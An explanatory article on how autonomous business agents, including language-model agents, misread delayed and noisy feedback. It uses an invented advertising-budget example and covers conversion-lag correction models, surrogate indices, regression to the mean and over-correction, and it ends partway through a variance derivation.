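# Autonomous agents acting on delayed and noisy feedback

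## How a daily agent's feedback loop works

An agent is a program or person that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents face the same choice every day, such as how much stock to order, what price to set, or how much to spend on advertising. Each looks at the results of earlier choices before making the next one, and that choice affects later results, which forms a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Here the two systems are the agent and the business. An agent that spent the same sum every morning and never looked at the sales figures would be running "open loop", because the results would not influence its spending.

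A daily business agent often waits days or weeks to learn what an action did, and the figures it learns from also move by chance. A thermostat has an easier feedback loop, because the room warms within minutes of the heating coming on and the thermometer is nearly right.

Researchers and companies now have language-model agents run businesses, both simulated and real, for months at a time. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads the records, decides what to do and issues commands through software tools. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), agents did the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), they ran a simulated software startup for 500 days. Outside simulation, the startup Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending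 machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, and AI-run stores and cafés followed within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*), and an agent was still running it in November (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer and shorter test from Andon Labs, models think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. Agents also manage advertising, and Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists late sales data and noisy alerts among the difficulties of building one.

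### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent sets a shop's advertising budget each morning. It spends $1,000 a day on ad clicks. Each day's clicks eventually lead to 50 sales on average, so advertising costs $20 per sale.

The customers do not all buy at once. Some click on Monday and buy within the hour, while others think about it until Thursday. The advertising platform credits every sale to the day of the click, so a customer who clicks on Monday and buys on Thursday adds one sale to Monday's count and none to Thursday's. Google Ads does the same in its standard columns. Akabas (2019), in *Understand conversions by time with new columns*, explained the reason: Google reports spending by the time of the click, so this rule sets a day's cost beside the sales that the cost produced. (Google added columns that count by date of purchase in 2019. The invented agent does not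 use them.)

For the clicks of one Monday, the record fills up like this:

| By the end of | Share of Monday's eventual sales on record | Sales on record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, the day of the click | 40% | 20 |
| Tuesday, one day after | 60% | 30 |
| Thursday, three days after | 80% | 40 |
| The next Monday, seven days after | 100% | 50 |

The middle column is the shop's maturity curve, the share of a day's eventual outcomes that the records contain after a given number of days.

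A week is not an extreme delay. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Tencent, reports delays of a few minutes to several days between a click and a "conversion" (a sale or other outcome the advertiser wants). In online shopping, a conversion can come at any time within 30 days of the click, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Google warns advertisers that its reports can add conversions up to 90 days after the click, long after the spending has been recorded.

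### One turn of the loop

On Monday morning, the agent observes by opening the platform's dashboard, which shows what the agent spent on each past day and how many sales the platform has credited to that day so far. The agent sees only records and cannot observe customers directly. Chen and colleagues set the same limit in their simulation, where the agent gets what a startup manager could plausibly see, such as dashboards, database records and social-media posts, but not how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay.

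The agent then decides what to do using its policy, the rule that leads from what it has observed to what it does. A policy can be a line of arithmetic, or whatever a language model does after reading the records and its own notes, in which case nobody may be able to write it down. Bansal and colleagues included a simple policy to compare the models against. Their Fixed Buying Rule uses no notes and never changes. Every morning it takes the past 14 days of sales, the stock on hand and on its way, and the suppliers' current quotes. It then orders enough from the supplier with the lowest quote to cover the customer orders that are due and the delivery time, with a buffer of a day and a half.

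A policy's gain is the share of the observed gap from the target that the agent corrects in one step. If the shop's agent aims at 50 sales a day and believes it is getting only 40, closing the gap of 10 sales at $20 each would take another $200 a day. An agent that adds the whole $200 has a gain of 1, and one that adds $100 has a gain of one half. The definition uses the observed gap because the agent responds to the gap it reads off the dashboard, which may differ from the actual one.

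Next the agent sets the budget, and the platform starts to spend it. The agent can choose a different budget on Tuesday, but it cannot recover the $1,000 spent on Monday.

Some of what an agent reads each day is a response to its own actions, and some of it would have happened anyway. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated cross-border shop built mostly at Alibaba, lets the agent adjust offers, order stock, buy advertising and answer customers until it chooses to end the day. The simulator then moves everything else forward. Buyers pick among all the sellers, competitors revise their own operations, shipments travel and bills fall due.

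Finally, the platform records the results and the agent reads them, which is also the first step of the next turn. In the wholesale simulation, each language model starts every day at 5 a.m. in a new conversation, with little more than a status dashboard and a notebook it has kept. It can make up to 60 tool calls, such as querying the records or placing orders, before it runs the day. The model no longer has access to earlier conversations, so if a decision from three weeks ago explains this morning's figures, it has to find that out from the notebook or the records.

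The agent also needs a measure of success, called a reward. This is a number that scores how well things went, and the policy is supposed to make it as large as possible over time. For the shop, the reward might be the profit on advertised sales after paying for the ads. If all sales are worth the same and the budget stays at $1,000, ranking the days by their eventual sales gives the same order as ranking them by profit. Monday's dashboard shows only the part of Monday's reward that has arrived so far. The simulations delay the reward further. Bansal and colleagues compute a single score after the 90th day, from the change in the value of the business, and Chen and colleagues use the cash in hand at the end of the 500 days. Until then, the agent can only guess how it is doing from the daily records.

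### Where lag enters

The feedback lag is the time between an action and when the agent can read its full outcome. It includes the time the outcome takes to happen, the time it takes to be recorded, and the wait until the agent's next scheduled run.

Slow effects account for most of the delay in many businesses. The shop's customers take days to decide. In the wholesale simulation, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its later orders, and the damage builds up over weeks. In the simulated startup, revenue follows billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and a mistake may go unnoticed until customers cancel or the company's reputation drops. Better record-keeping would not make these effects visible on the day of the decision, because they have not happened yet.

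Recording can also be slow, so that an event has happened but does not yet appear in the figures. Google's *About data freshness* gives the delay for most account statistics as less than three hours. For conversions, it is up to 15 hours if the advertiser uses a crediting method other than "last click", which gives all the credit to the last ad the customer clicked. Google compiles some reports only once a day, and one column, on how well pages work on mobile phones, can be two weeks old. Google's *About conversion lag reporting* uses "conversion lag" only for the delay between the click and the customer's action, and so excludes recording delays. The invented shop's maturity curve combines both delays. When 30 of Monday's 50 sales are on record by Tuesday night, the agent cannot tell from the curve whether the other 20 customers are still deciding or have bought something that the platform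 has yet to process.

The last part is how often the agent checks for feedback. The shop's agent reads the dashboard only in the morning, so if the platform records a sale at ten on Monday, the agent sees it on Tuesday. The startup simulation gives the agent one turn per simulated week, so it can take up to a simulated week to see news.

The shop's agent sets Monday's budget on Monday morning. The record of that day's sales is complete by the end of the following Monday, and the agent reads it on Tuesday morning, eight days after setting the budget. In the meantime, it has set seven more budgets. Checking every hour would get the agent the final count less than a day sooner, because it would still have to wait a week for customers to buy and the platform to catch up.

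### Where noise enters

Noise is variation in a measured outcome that no action or lasting change caused. The simplest source is chance in the outcome itself. The shop's 50 sales are an average over many days, and each person who clicks may or may not buy for reasons unrelated to the budget. The same $1,000 might bring 44 sales from one day's clicks and 57 from the next. Chen and colleagues include this kind of chance in their simulator. It calculates the expected number of new prospective customers from a group, given the advertising, the company's reputation, the state of the market and other factors. It then draws the actual number from a Poisson distribution, the standard model of how many independent events happen in a fixed period, so two identical days can produce different numbers of prospects.

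Measurement also adds errors. Google sometimes removes clicks that it later judges invalid, which changes the figures for past days. According to Google's *Report data freshness and availability*, Campaign Manager 360 keeps adding data for up to 30 days, partly because it is still checking whether clicks and conversions were genuine. Search Ads 360, another Google product, scales up some conversion figures to account for sales it cannot observe directly, so the reported number is partly an estimate. This scaling also means that the data can take 24 to 48 hours to complete.

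Some measurement errors are systematic. When the simulated wholesaler runs out of broccoli, the sales log doesn't record the walk-in customers who wanted some, so it understates demand. Unlike random noise, which raises a figure as often as it lowers it, stockouts only lower recorded sales. The error results from the agent's own earlier order, and if the agent treats recorded sales as demand, it may order too little again.

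Feedback can also carry noise from the sensors into the behavior of the system, which FBSwiki lists among its drawbacks. Suppose one day's clicks bring the shop 44 sales by pure chance, and an agent with a gain of 1 reads the complete count. It sees six sales missing and adds $120 to the next budget, even though nothing about the shop or its customers has changed.

### Late, noisy and hard to credit

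Pan and colleagues distinguish two problems: evidence is noisy, and feedback is "delayed and difficult to attribute". Delay and difficulty of attribution are better treated as separate problems too, because a late result can be easy to attribute and a prompt one impossible. Three variations on the shop example show the differences.

In a case with delay but no noise, every $1,000 brings exactly 50 sales on the schedule in the table, and nothing else affects them. On Tuesday morning the agent can see 20 of Monday's sales. The other 30 arrive later, and eight days after the decision the agent knows exactly what Monday's budget achieved.

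Now suppose the feedback is noisy but not delayed. Every customer buys within a minute of clicking, and the platform records the sale at once. By Monday night the agent has a final count of 44 sales for Monday, but it can't determine whether the ads have become less effective or this was just a poor day within normal variation.

In the remaining variation, the figures are prompt and free of chance, but the agent raises the budget to $1,200 on the same morning that the shop's owner cuts prices. Sales rise from 50 to 65. The count is exact, but it does not show how many of the 15 extra sales came from the advertising. The effects of the agent's own actions can also be hard to separate, as when a customer clicks on one ad on Monday and another on Wednesday, and then buys. Working out which earlier action produced a later result is called credit assignment. Bansal and colleagues trace the problem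 back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

In practice, delay, chance variation and real changes can occur together and look the same on the agent's dashboard. Suppose that on Tuesday morning the dashboard shows 16 sales for Monday instead of the usual 20. Monday's customers may be taking longer to decide, in which case the total will still reach 50. The dip may also be chance, or something may have changed, such as the ads, a competitor starting a sale, or the effect of the owner's price increase last week. The agent has to set Tuesday's budget before the day starts, with only this early count to go on.

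## Why the most recent days look worse than they were

The shop pays for Monday's clicks on Monday, but the sales from those clicks arrive over the following week. On any morning, the records for the last few days therefore include all of the spending but only some of the sales. Dividing spending by sales gives a cost per sale that is too high. This happens even if every day is the same and chance plays no part.

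This is why Google warns advertisers that their latest results may look weaker than earlier ones, with fewer conversions and a higher cost per conversion.

The maturity curve determines the size of the error. If the dashboard has recorded a fraction F of a day's eventual sales, it shows a cost per sale equal to the true cost divided by F. The invented shop's true cost is $20 per sale, but its agent sees $50 when 40% of a day's sales are recorded, $33 at 60%, $25 at 80%, and $20 only when all of them are recorded.

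The shop's curve is invented, but it is close to a measured one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, plotted the curve for a sample of ad clicks on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Of the total value of purchases made within seven days of a click, 40% came from immediate purchases, and a little over 60% had arrived within one day.

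### A rule that cuts a healthy budget

Suppose the owner tells the agent to cut the budget by 20% whenever a sale costs more than $25. Each morning the agent applies this rule to the clicks from two days earlier, 60% of whose sales have been recorded by then. Assume that sales rise and fall in proportion to the budget, so a sale really costs $20 throughout.

| Morning | Clicks the agent judges | Spent on them | Sales on record (rounded) | Cost per sale it reads | New budget |
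|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Monday's | $1,000 | 30 | $33 | $800 |
| Thursday | Tuesday's | $1,000 | 30 | $33 | $640 |
| Friday | Wednesday's | $800 | 24 | $33 | $512 |
| Saturday | Thursday's | $640 | 19 | $33 | $410 |
| Sunday | Friday's | $512 | 15 | $33 | $328 |

After five cuts, the shop is spending $328 a day and getting about 16 sales instead of 50, though nothing was ever wrong with the ads. The measured cost per sale stays at $33 because each cut reduces spending and sales by the same proportion. On Tuesday of the second week, the agent could read the first Monday's complete record, which shows a cost of $20 per sale, but by then the budget is down to $262.

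An agent with a sales target makes the opposite mistake. If the target is 50 sales a day, only 30 have been recorded so far and the gain is 1, the agent adds $400 to the budget to replace 20 sales that will come in anyway.

Looking at a longer period reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the error has the same sign every day and so doesn't partly cancel as random errors do. If we interpolate linearly between the known points of the shop's maturity curve, the data for the last seven days are about 74% complete, which gives a cost of $27 per sale, compared with $20 for the seven days before. To an agent comparing the two weeks, costs appear to have risen by about a third, and they will appear to have risen by the same amount next week.

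The delay also distorts comparisons between products. Suppose the shop advertises umbrellas and sofas, and the true advertising cost is $20 per sale for both. If 90% of umbrella sales but only 30% of sofa sales have been recorded after a day, the agent calculates a cost per sale of $22 for umbrellas and $67 for sofas. It may then move advertising money away from sofas only because people take longer to decide to buy one.

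### Waiting for complete records

The agent could ignore any day whose record is still filling up, which in the shop means judging only days that are at least a week old. The reading would then be $20 every morning, and the rule would leave the budget alone. If every day were identical, it would be enough to wait until 80% of a day's sales were recorded, because the reading would then be $25, which does not exceed the limit. In practice, one more missing sale would push it over.

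Waiting for complete records delays the response when something really does go wrong. If the ads become much less effective on a Monday, an agent that waits reads the first bad record on Tuesday of the next week, after eight days and $8,000 of spending. Some failures would be clear much sooner. A day with no sales at all by the next morning is alarming however incomplete its record is, but an agent that ignores partial records would miss this early sign.

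Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in models that predict how much a customer will spend after a click. They updated one model daily, using only records that had collected purchases for the full seven days. They updated another at every purchase, using the value recorded so far. The second model's fresher data helped it rank clicks by value more accurately. Its AUC was 0.8165 against 0.8055, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But the purchases missing from its data made its estimates of that value slightly less accurate, with 24.95% falling within 20% of the true value, against 25.56% for the first model.

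This suggests using old and new data for different purposes. An agent might estimate the cost of a sale from weeks with complete data, and use the recent days only to check for a sudden change.

### Correcting for sales that have yet to arrive

The agent can also estimate the final count from the partial one. If 60% of a day's sales are usually on record after one day, and 30 are recorded, the agent can estimate a total of 30 / 0.6 = 50 sales, at a cost of $20 each. For a longer period, it can multiply each day's spending by that day's maturity before dividing by the recorded sales. The shop spent $7,000 over the last seven days, which this adjustment reduces to $5,200. With 260 sales recorded for those days, the cost per sale is again $5,200 / 260 = $20.

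Google offers advertisers a forecast of this kind. Its conversion lag reporting predicts how cost per conversion and return on ad spend may change after adjusting for late conversions. It covers search campaigns, some app campaigns and Performance Max, Google's automated campaign type. Google's "Explanations" feature also lists conversion delay as a cause of poor recent results when it detects a lot of lag in past data.

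An agent that builds its own maturity curve needs to know how many sales had been counted for each past day after one day, two days and so on. If the dashboard shows only the latest count, the agent has to save that count every morning or get the time of every click and sale. It can then calculate, for days that are now complete, what share of the final sales was visible at each age.

The corrected figure is less certain than a complete count. When customers decide independently, a count that averages n has a standard deviation of about the square root of n, which is 5.5 for 30 sales (18%) and 7.1 for 50 sales (14%). Dividing the 30 recorded sales by 0.6 also enlarges the error, so the corrected estimate is 50 sales give or take 9, compared with 50 give or take 7 for a complete record. After the first day, with 20 sales on record, the relative error is 22%.

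Dividing also assumes that a shortfall among the early buyers will continue among the late ones. Suppose only 24 of Monday's sales are on record by Tuesday night, instead of the usual 30. Division gives a total of 40. But if the six missing sales were just bad luck, the usual 20 later sales should still arrive, for a total of 44. The better estimate depends on whether the ads have become less effective.

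A more serious failure comes when the delay pattern changes. Say customers hear of a discount next weekend and hold off, so that only 20 of Monday's 50 sales arrive by Tuesday night. The agent divides 20 by 0.6, gets 33 sales at $30 each, and cuts the budget of a campaign that is doing as well as ever. A change can also hide a real problem. If the ads now bring only 40 sales but a free-delivery offer makes people buy sooner, 30 may be on record by Tuesday night, and the agent estimates 50 and concludes that all is well. It can confirm that the delay pattern has changed only when the sales data for those days is complete, a week later.

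### Estimating the chance of a sale and its delay together

One curve for a whole shop averages over customers and products that behave differently, but an advertising platform has to value each click, so it needs to estimate the chance that the click will lead to a sale. It learns this from past clicks, and many recent ones have not led to a sale yet. Counting those as failures makes the model undervalue recent clicks, which is the same problem the shop has, but for single clicks.

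The model that Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed for this became the starting point for much later work. It has two parts. One is the probability p that a click ever leads to a sale. The other is a delay distribution F(a), the probability that the sale has arrived by age a if it is going to arrive at all. Together they give the probability that the records already contain a sale:

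P(sale on record by age a) = p × F(a)

The probability that a click has not led to a sale so far is 1 − p × F(a), which covers both the customers who will never buy and those who will buy later. Fitting the model means finding the p and F that make the whole record most probable, where both depend on the features of the click. *Display advertising* (2017) classifies the method as a mixture model fitted by maximum likelihood.

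Suppose the shop's $1,000 buys 1,000 clicks on Monday, and 5% of them eventually lead to a sale. By Tuesday night, 30 have done so and 20 of the other 970 still will, so a click without a sale has a 2.1% chance of leading to one. That chance falls to 1.0% by Thursday night and to zero after a week. The longer a click goes without a sale, the closer the model comes to counting it as a failure.

In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) kept the product of the two parts but changed how a model learns them. They worked at the Chinese company Kuaishou on advertising for its Kwai app, where models need updates at least daily but a sale can come 30 days after the click. Early records alone cannot separate the two parts, because a low p with fast buyers can produce the same count after an hour as a high p with slow buyers. TWICE therefore learns from clicks and sales in two separate streams. Each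 click enters once, by default an hour after it happens, and updates the estimate of p. Whenever a sale arrives, it updates only the delay distribution.

Even a simple agent can misjudge delays if it learns them from arriving sales, because the mix of newer and older clicks behind those sales changes with the advertising budget. If the shop doubles its advertising today, most of tonight's sales will come from today's clicks, and the average delay will look short. After a week of budget cuts, a disproportionate share of sales will come from older clicks, and the average delay will look long. Customers' habits have not changed in either case. TWICE corrects for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of sales expected from clicks of that age.

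The researchers tested TWICE on 15.6 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They compared it against two reference models. One treated the outcome after the short observation period as final, and the other received complete 30-day outcomes at once, which is impossible in practice. Chapelle's model closed 17.5% of the AUC gap between these two, the best earlier method closed 57.2%, and TWICE closed 81.8%. On Kuaishou's own data, the figures were 9.3%, 56.0% and 72.7%. The whole gap on the Criteo data was only 0.0073, so the absolute gains there were small. TWICE's advantage over the best earlier method on the Criteo data grew with the delay. It was tiny for sales within an hour of the click and largest for those that took more than two weeks.

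A live experiment gives better evidence that the correction is worth money. For eight days, TWICE ranked ads for 10% of Kwai's traffic. Compared with the existing model, which already had a correction for delay, it raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. The old model predicted 96.1% of the conversions that eventually happened, and TWICE predicted 99.0%. The researchers used corrected data to make decisions by the hour, but they waited until every click in the test had had its full 30 days so that they could judge those decisions on complete data.

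#### When one click brings several purchases or a refund

The value of sales is harder to measure than their number because a single click on Taobao can lead to several purchases, and the record may be incomplete even after the first. In the data of Li, Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the clicks that led to a purchase led to more than one. Their system, READER, includes a "label calibrator" that predicts how far the recorded value falls below the final value, using the features of the click, the time since it happened and the number of purchases so far. Adding the calibrator to an otherwise identical model cut the average error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.851 to 0.774.

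The calibrator also overcorrects. After a customer's last purchase, it still adds an amount for future purchases, because no one can know yet that it was the last. Once the seven days are over, READER partly undoes this and also trains on the true value, which lowers the average error further, to 0.752. Individual predictions can still be poor after a correction removes most of the bias from the average. The full system came within 20% of the true value for only 26% of clicks.

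A recent day is missing some of its sales, which makes it look worse, but it is also missing most of its refunds, which makes it look better. If five of the shop's 50 customers return their purchase in the third week, Monday's count climbs to 50 and then falls to 45. Scaling up the early count would miss the fall. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts the chance of a sale and the chance of a refund separately, with a correction for each delay. In the paper's tests, this approach overestimated kept sales by 4%, compared with 24% for a simple model that predicted them directly.

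They also compared waiting for complete data with correcting fresh data, measuring how much of the AUC gap each method closed between a model that never updated and one with instant access to complete outcomes. Training daily on complete records closed 42% of the gap, the best existing correction method closed 69%, and their own system, TESLA, closed 81%. These tests measure predictions on Taobao clicks, not the profit of an agent that acts on them, but they support the Kwai experiment's finding that correcting fresh data can beat waiting.

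All of these methods still depend on stable delays. Li, Sha and colleagues assume that buyers within a group, such as those who see the same kind of ad on the same kind of device, keep the same delay pattern over the 30 days, which they say is only approximately true in production. The methods can account for differences between groups, but a sudden change within every group, such as buyers waiting for next weekend's discount, would cause the same error in them as in the shop's agent.

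### Sales that never reach the records

Waiting and correcting only help with sales that will eventually be recorded. Platforms stop crediting sales to a click after a fixed period, called the attribution window. If the window is seven days, a customer who clicks on Monday and buys nine days later never appears in Monday's count. *Stochastic bandit models for delayed conversions* distinguishes an idealized case, in which the learner can observe every conversion, however late, from a more realistic one, in which late conversions stay hidden. The shop's maturity curve would reach 100% in both cases because it only counts recorded sales. If one customer in ten buys too late to be counted, and the complete record shows a cost of $20 per sale, the true cost is $18.

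A sale lost to an empty shelf also leaves no record. Suppose an average of 50 customers a day want the same product at the shop's counter. The shop starts each day with 50 in stock, and once a month it resets that level to the average of its recorded daily sales. On quiet days it records fewer than 50 sales, and on busy days it sells out and records exactly 50. With ordinary chance variation, the average comes to about 47, so the shop stocks 47. The next average is about 45, and the one after that about 44, even though demand has not changed. The simulated produce wholesaler in the previous section has the same gap in its sales log.

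Waiting won't fill this gap, and the maturity curve doesn't show it. The agent also needs the stock records to tell a day when 47 people wanted the product from a day when it sold out after 47 sales. It should then treat demand on the sold-out day as "at least 47". Statisticians call such a value censored, and it can enter an estimate in the same way as a click that has not yet led to a sale.

If the agent also has a record of when the shelf emptied, it can roughly estimate the day's demand. Suppose the last of 40 units sold at four o'clock, and 80% of customers usually come before then. Demand for the day was probably about 40 / 0.8 = 50 units. Stocking more than seems necessary for a few days would measure demand directly, but some goods would go unsold.

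### Using an early indicator

Corrections need at least some sales, and a shop that sells fitted kitchens might wait weeks for its first sale. Meanwhile, its agent could look at an early indicator, such as requests for a quote or visits to the showroom. An early indicator is a quantity seen soon after an action and used in place of the later outcome it is meant to predict.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain how to combine several early indicators and when the result can stand in for the outcome. Their method combines an experiment that has run long enough to show the indicators but not the outcome with older data that includes both but doesn't record who got the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome predicted from the older data for someone with given indicators and characteristics. The analyst calculates it for each person in the experiment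 and compares the treated group's average with that of the rest.

In the simplest case this is a weighted sum. Suppose that in the invented shop's old data, each extra filled basket goes with 0.5 extra sales, and each extra visit of more than two minutes with 0.1. The agent shows a new ad to a random half of its audience. By evening, that half has filled 10 more baskets and made 20 more long visits than the other. The predicted effect of the new ad is 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 7 extra sales, and the agent has this estimate a week before the final count.

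For the prediction to be right, three conditions have to hold:

- People must end up in the treatment or comparison group at random, or for reasons that the analysis accounts for.
- Among people with the same indicators and characteristics, knowing who got the treatment must not help predict the outcome. This condition, called surrogacy, fails if the action affects the outcome by some route that bypasses the indicators. It also fails if something unobserved influences both the indicators and the outcome.
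- The link between indicators and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the experiment. This is comparability.

Athey and colleagues illustrate how surrogacy can fail with a clickbait ad. In data from informative ads, people who click are interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. A misleading ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested. At the shop, 1,000 clicks have always meant 50 sales. If a clickbait headline brings 1,500 clicks but still only 50 sales, an agent that relies on clicks predicts 75 sales and calculates that its cost per sale has dropped to $13. Measuring time spent on the website as well would help expose the difference, which is a reason to use several indicators.

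Neither the experiment nor the old data contains both the treatment and the outcome, so they cannot show that the conditions hold. If surrogacy can fail by any amount and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are compatible with every possible effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a method for handling unobserved influences, but it also assumes that the action has no direct effect on the outcome. Confidence in an index therefore has to come from cases where someone waited to observe the outcome.

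Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over 36 quarters. They hid Riverside's long-term results and learned the link between early and long-term employment from three other places in California. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The plain average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, almost double the true long-term effect, because the program's benefit faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1. The index worked well here with enough early data, but nobody would have known in advance that six quarters was enough.

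#### The test at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, ran a much broader check. They tested whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days in 200 past experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms, which included 1,098 variants. Their only indicators were the daily values of the measure they wanted to predict. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time.

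That figure makes the index look somewhat better than it is. About 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have been right that often. The 14 days were also part of the 63-day average that the index was predicting. The results for variants worth launching are more informative. Of the variants the index would have launched, 79% were also winners at 63 days, and it found 65% of all the winners. It never recommended a variant that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

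The researchers argue that missing a third of the winners is acceptable. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many winners as before, but shortening each one from two months to two weeks lets it run up to four times as many. This argument works for a company that runs hundreds of experiments, but a shop with one advertising budget has far fewer chances to make up for a mistake.

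#### Where early and late effects diverge

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants thought early results usually point in the right direction, since an effect is rarely positive early and negative later, or the reverse. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, an early reading of the outcome itself, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. The shop's 30 / 0.6 is an estimate of that kind.

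The exceptions they named include pricing, changes to the quality of content, and games that get more money out of players, who then leave. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above that of a comparison group. An effect can also keep the same sign but change a lot in size. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. An agent that sets prices or decides how many ads to show works in some of the areas where early indicators are least reliable.

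Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. One reason is that a change often stays in place after the early measurements end and keeps affecting customers in ways those measurements could not capture. A daily budget or price can have the same problem. Their alternative finds past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one, and uses their known later effects to predict the new one's, without predicting individual outcomes. In their DoorDash example, it predicts the effect at day 55 from the first 20 days.

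This needs a large stock of finished experiments, which few companies have and a single shop certainly does not. The workshop report also warns about this type of prediction, because chance alone can make early and late effects seem related. A group that happens to contain keen customers will look good both early and late. Sigerson and colleagues note that the pattern shows up even in sham experiments, where an analyst shuffles the groups at random and there is no treatment effect. Measuring the early effect in one half of the customers and the late effect in the other half removes the problem.

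An agent that chooses its actions by an early indicator can also make that indicator useless for prediction. One workshop participant described how human teams do this. A team learns that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. The shop's agent could do the same with filled baskets, for instance by offering a prize draw to anyone who fills one. Because its outcomes take only a week, it can compare each prediction with the sales that followed and notice when they stop matching. But the platforms at the workshop often care about results six months out, and the participants concluded that there is no substitute for running at least some experiments that long.

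## Telling a bad day from a bad trend

Even with complete records, the agent would still face noise. Suppose the shop's platform records every sale on the day of the click, so the agent reads a final count each evening and sets the next budget in the morning. The agent spends $1,000 a day, and nothing about the ads or the customers changes. If customers decide independently, the daily number of sales follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of 42 or fewer sales, at least 15% below average, is then about 14%, so the shop has a day that bad about once a week.

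Real sales usually vary more than this, because things such as the weather and paydays affect many customers at once. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 7, more than one day in five would be that bad.

Tracking more figures produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent tracks 20 figures and flags any figure that falls in a range it would enter by chance 5% of the time. If the figures vary independently, the probability of a day with no flags is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the agent will raise at least one flag on 64% of days when nothing is wrong. The percentage is lower in practice because clicks, filled baskets and sales tend to move together, but an agent that investigates every flag will still spend much of its time on random variation.

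### Why the day after a bad day is usually better

Suppose the agent rewrites its ad headline after every day with 42 sales or fewer, and the wording has no effect on sales. Those bad days average 39 sales, and the days after them average 50, the same as the overall average. Sales therefore rise by 11 on average after a rewrite, and they rise more than nine times in ten. An agent that keeps notes on what works would wrongly conclude that new headlines increase sales.

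Regression to the mean is the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by one closer to the average. It affects any result that depends partly on chance, because an extreme result is usually partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates this with a simulation of 25 people who each predict 12 coin flips. One of them gets 10 right, but that person's expected score the next time is still only 6.

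*Quotation* reproduces a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a flight instructor who rejected the idea that praise helps people learn. The instructor said that cadets he praised for a clean maneuver generally did worse on the next try, while cadets he screamed at generally did better. Kahneman realized that this reasoning was a mistake, because people tend to praise unusually good results and punish unusually bad ones, so chance alone would produce the same pattern.

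*Punishment Without Cause* (Notz, Boschman and Bruning, 2001) tested in a field experiment whether people draw the wrong lesson from random variation. The subordinates' performance was entirely random, so nothing a leader did could affect it. The results only partly supported the prediction that leaders would learn to trust punishment over reward.

The shop's agent can check whether rewriting the headline helps by sometimes doing nothing. After each bad day, it could flip a coin and rewrite the headline only on heads. If sales recover by about 11 either way, the rewriting didn't cause the recovery.

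### Correcting a stable process

Reacting to chance can also make results worse. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a marble and a funnel, an idea he credited to Lloyd Nelson of the Nashua Corporation, according to Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics*. Someone repeatedly drops the marble through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper and marks where it stops. The marble rolls a little differently each time, so the marks scatter around the target.

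In the first version, nobody touches the funnel. In another, the person moves it after each drop to offset the last error. If the marble stops two inches to the left of the target, they move the funnel two inches to the right. This doubles the variance of the marks, even though it looks like a sensible correction. Deming called such adjustments "tampering", according to the Deming Institute. Pyzdek adds in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* that people can tamper indefinitely without noticing, because the results are more scattered but still stable.

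The shop's agent does the same thing with a target of 50 sales and a gain of 1. When chance lowers the count to 44, it adds $120 to the budget to win back the six missing sales. If the next day's luck is three sales above average, the count is 50 + 6 + 3 = 59 instead of 53. That is nine sales above target, so the agent cuts the budget by $180. The variance doubles because each count contains that day's luck plus a correction for the previous day's luck.

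For a smaller gain q, let e be the day's chance deviation, with variance σ², and let u be the number of extra sales that the corrections so far should bring. The agent sees a gap of u + e and corrects a share q of it, so the next day begins with

new u = u − q(u + e) = (1 − q)u − qe

The day's luck is independent of the earlier corrections, so the variances add. Once the process settles, u has the same variance U every day:

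U = (1 − q)²U + q²σ², which gives U = σ² × q / (2 − q)

The variance of daily sales is the variance of the corrections plus that of the day's own luck:

U + σ² = σ² × 2 / (2 − q)

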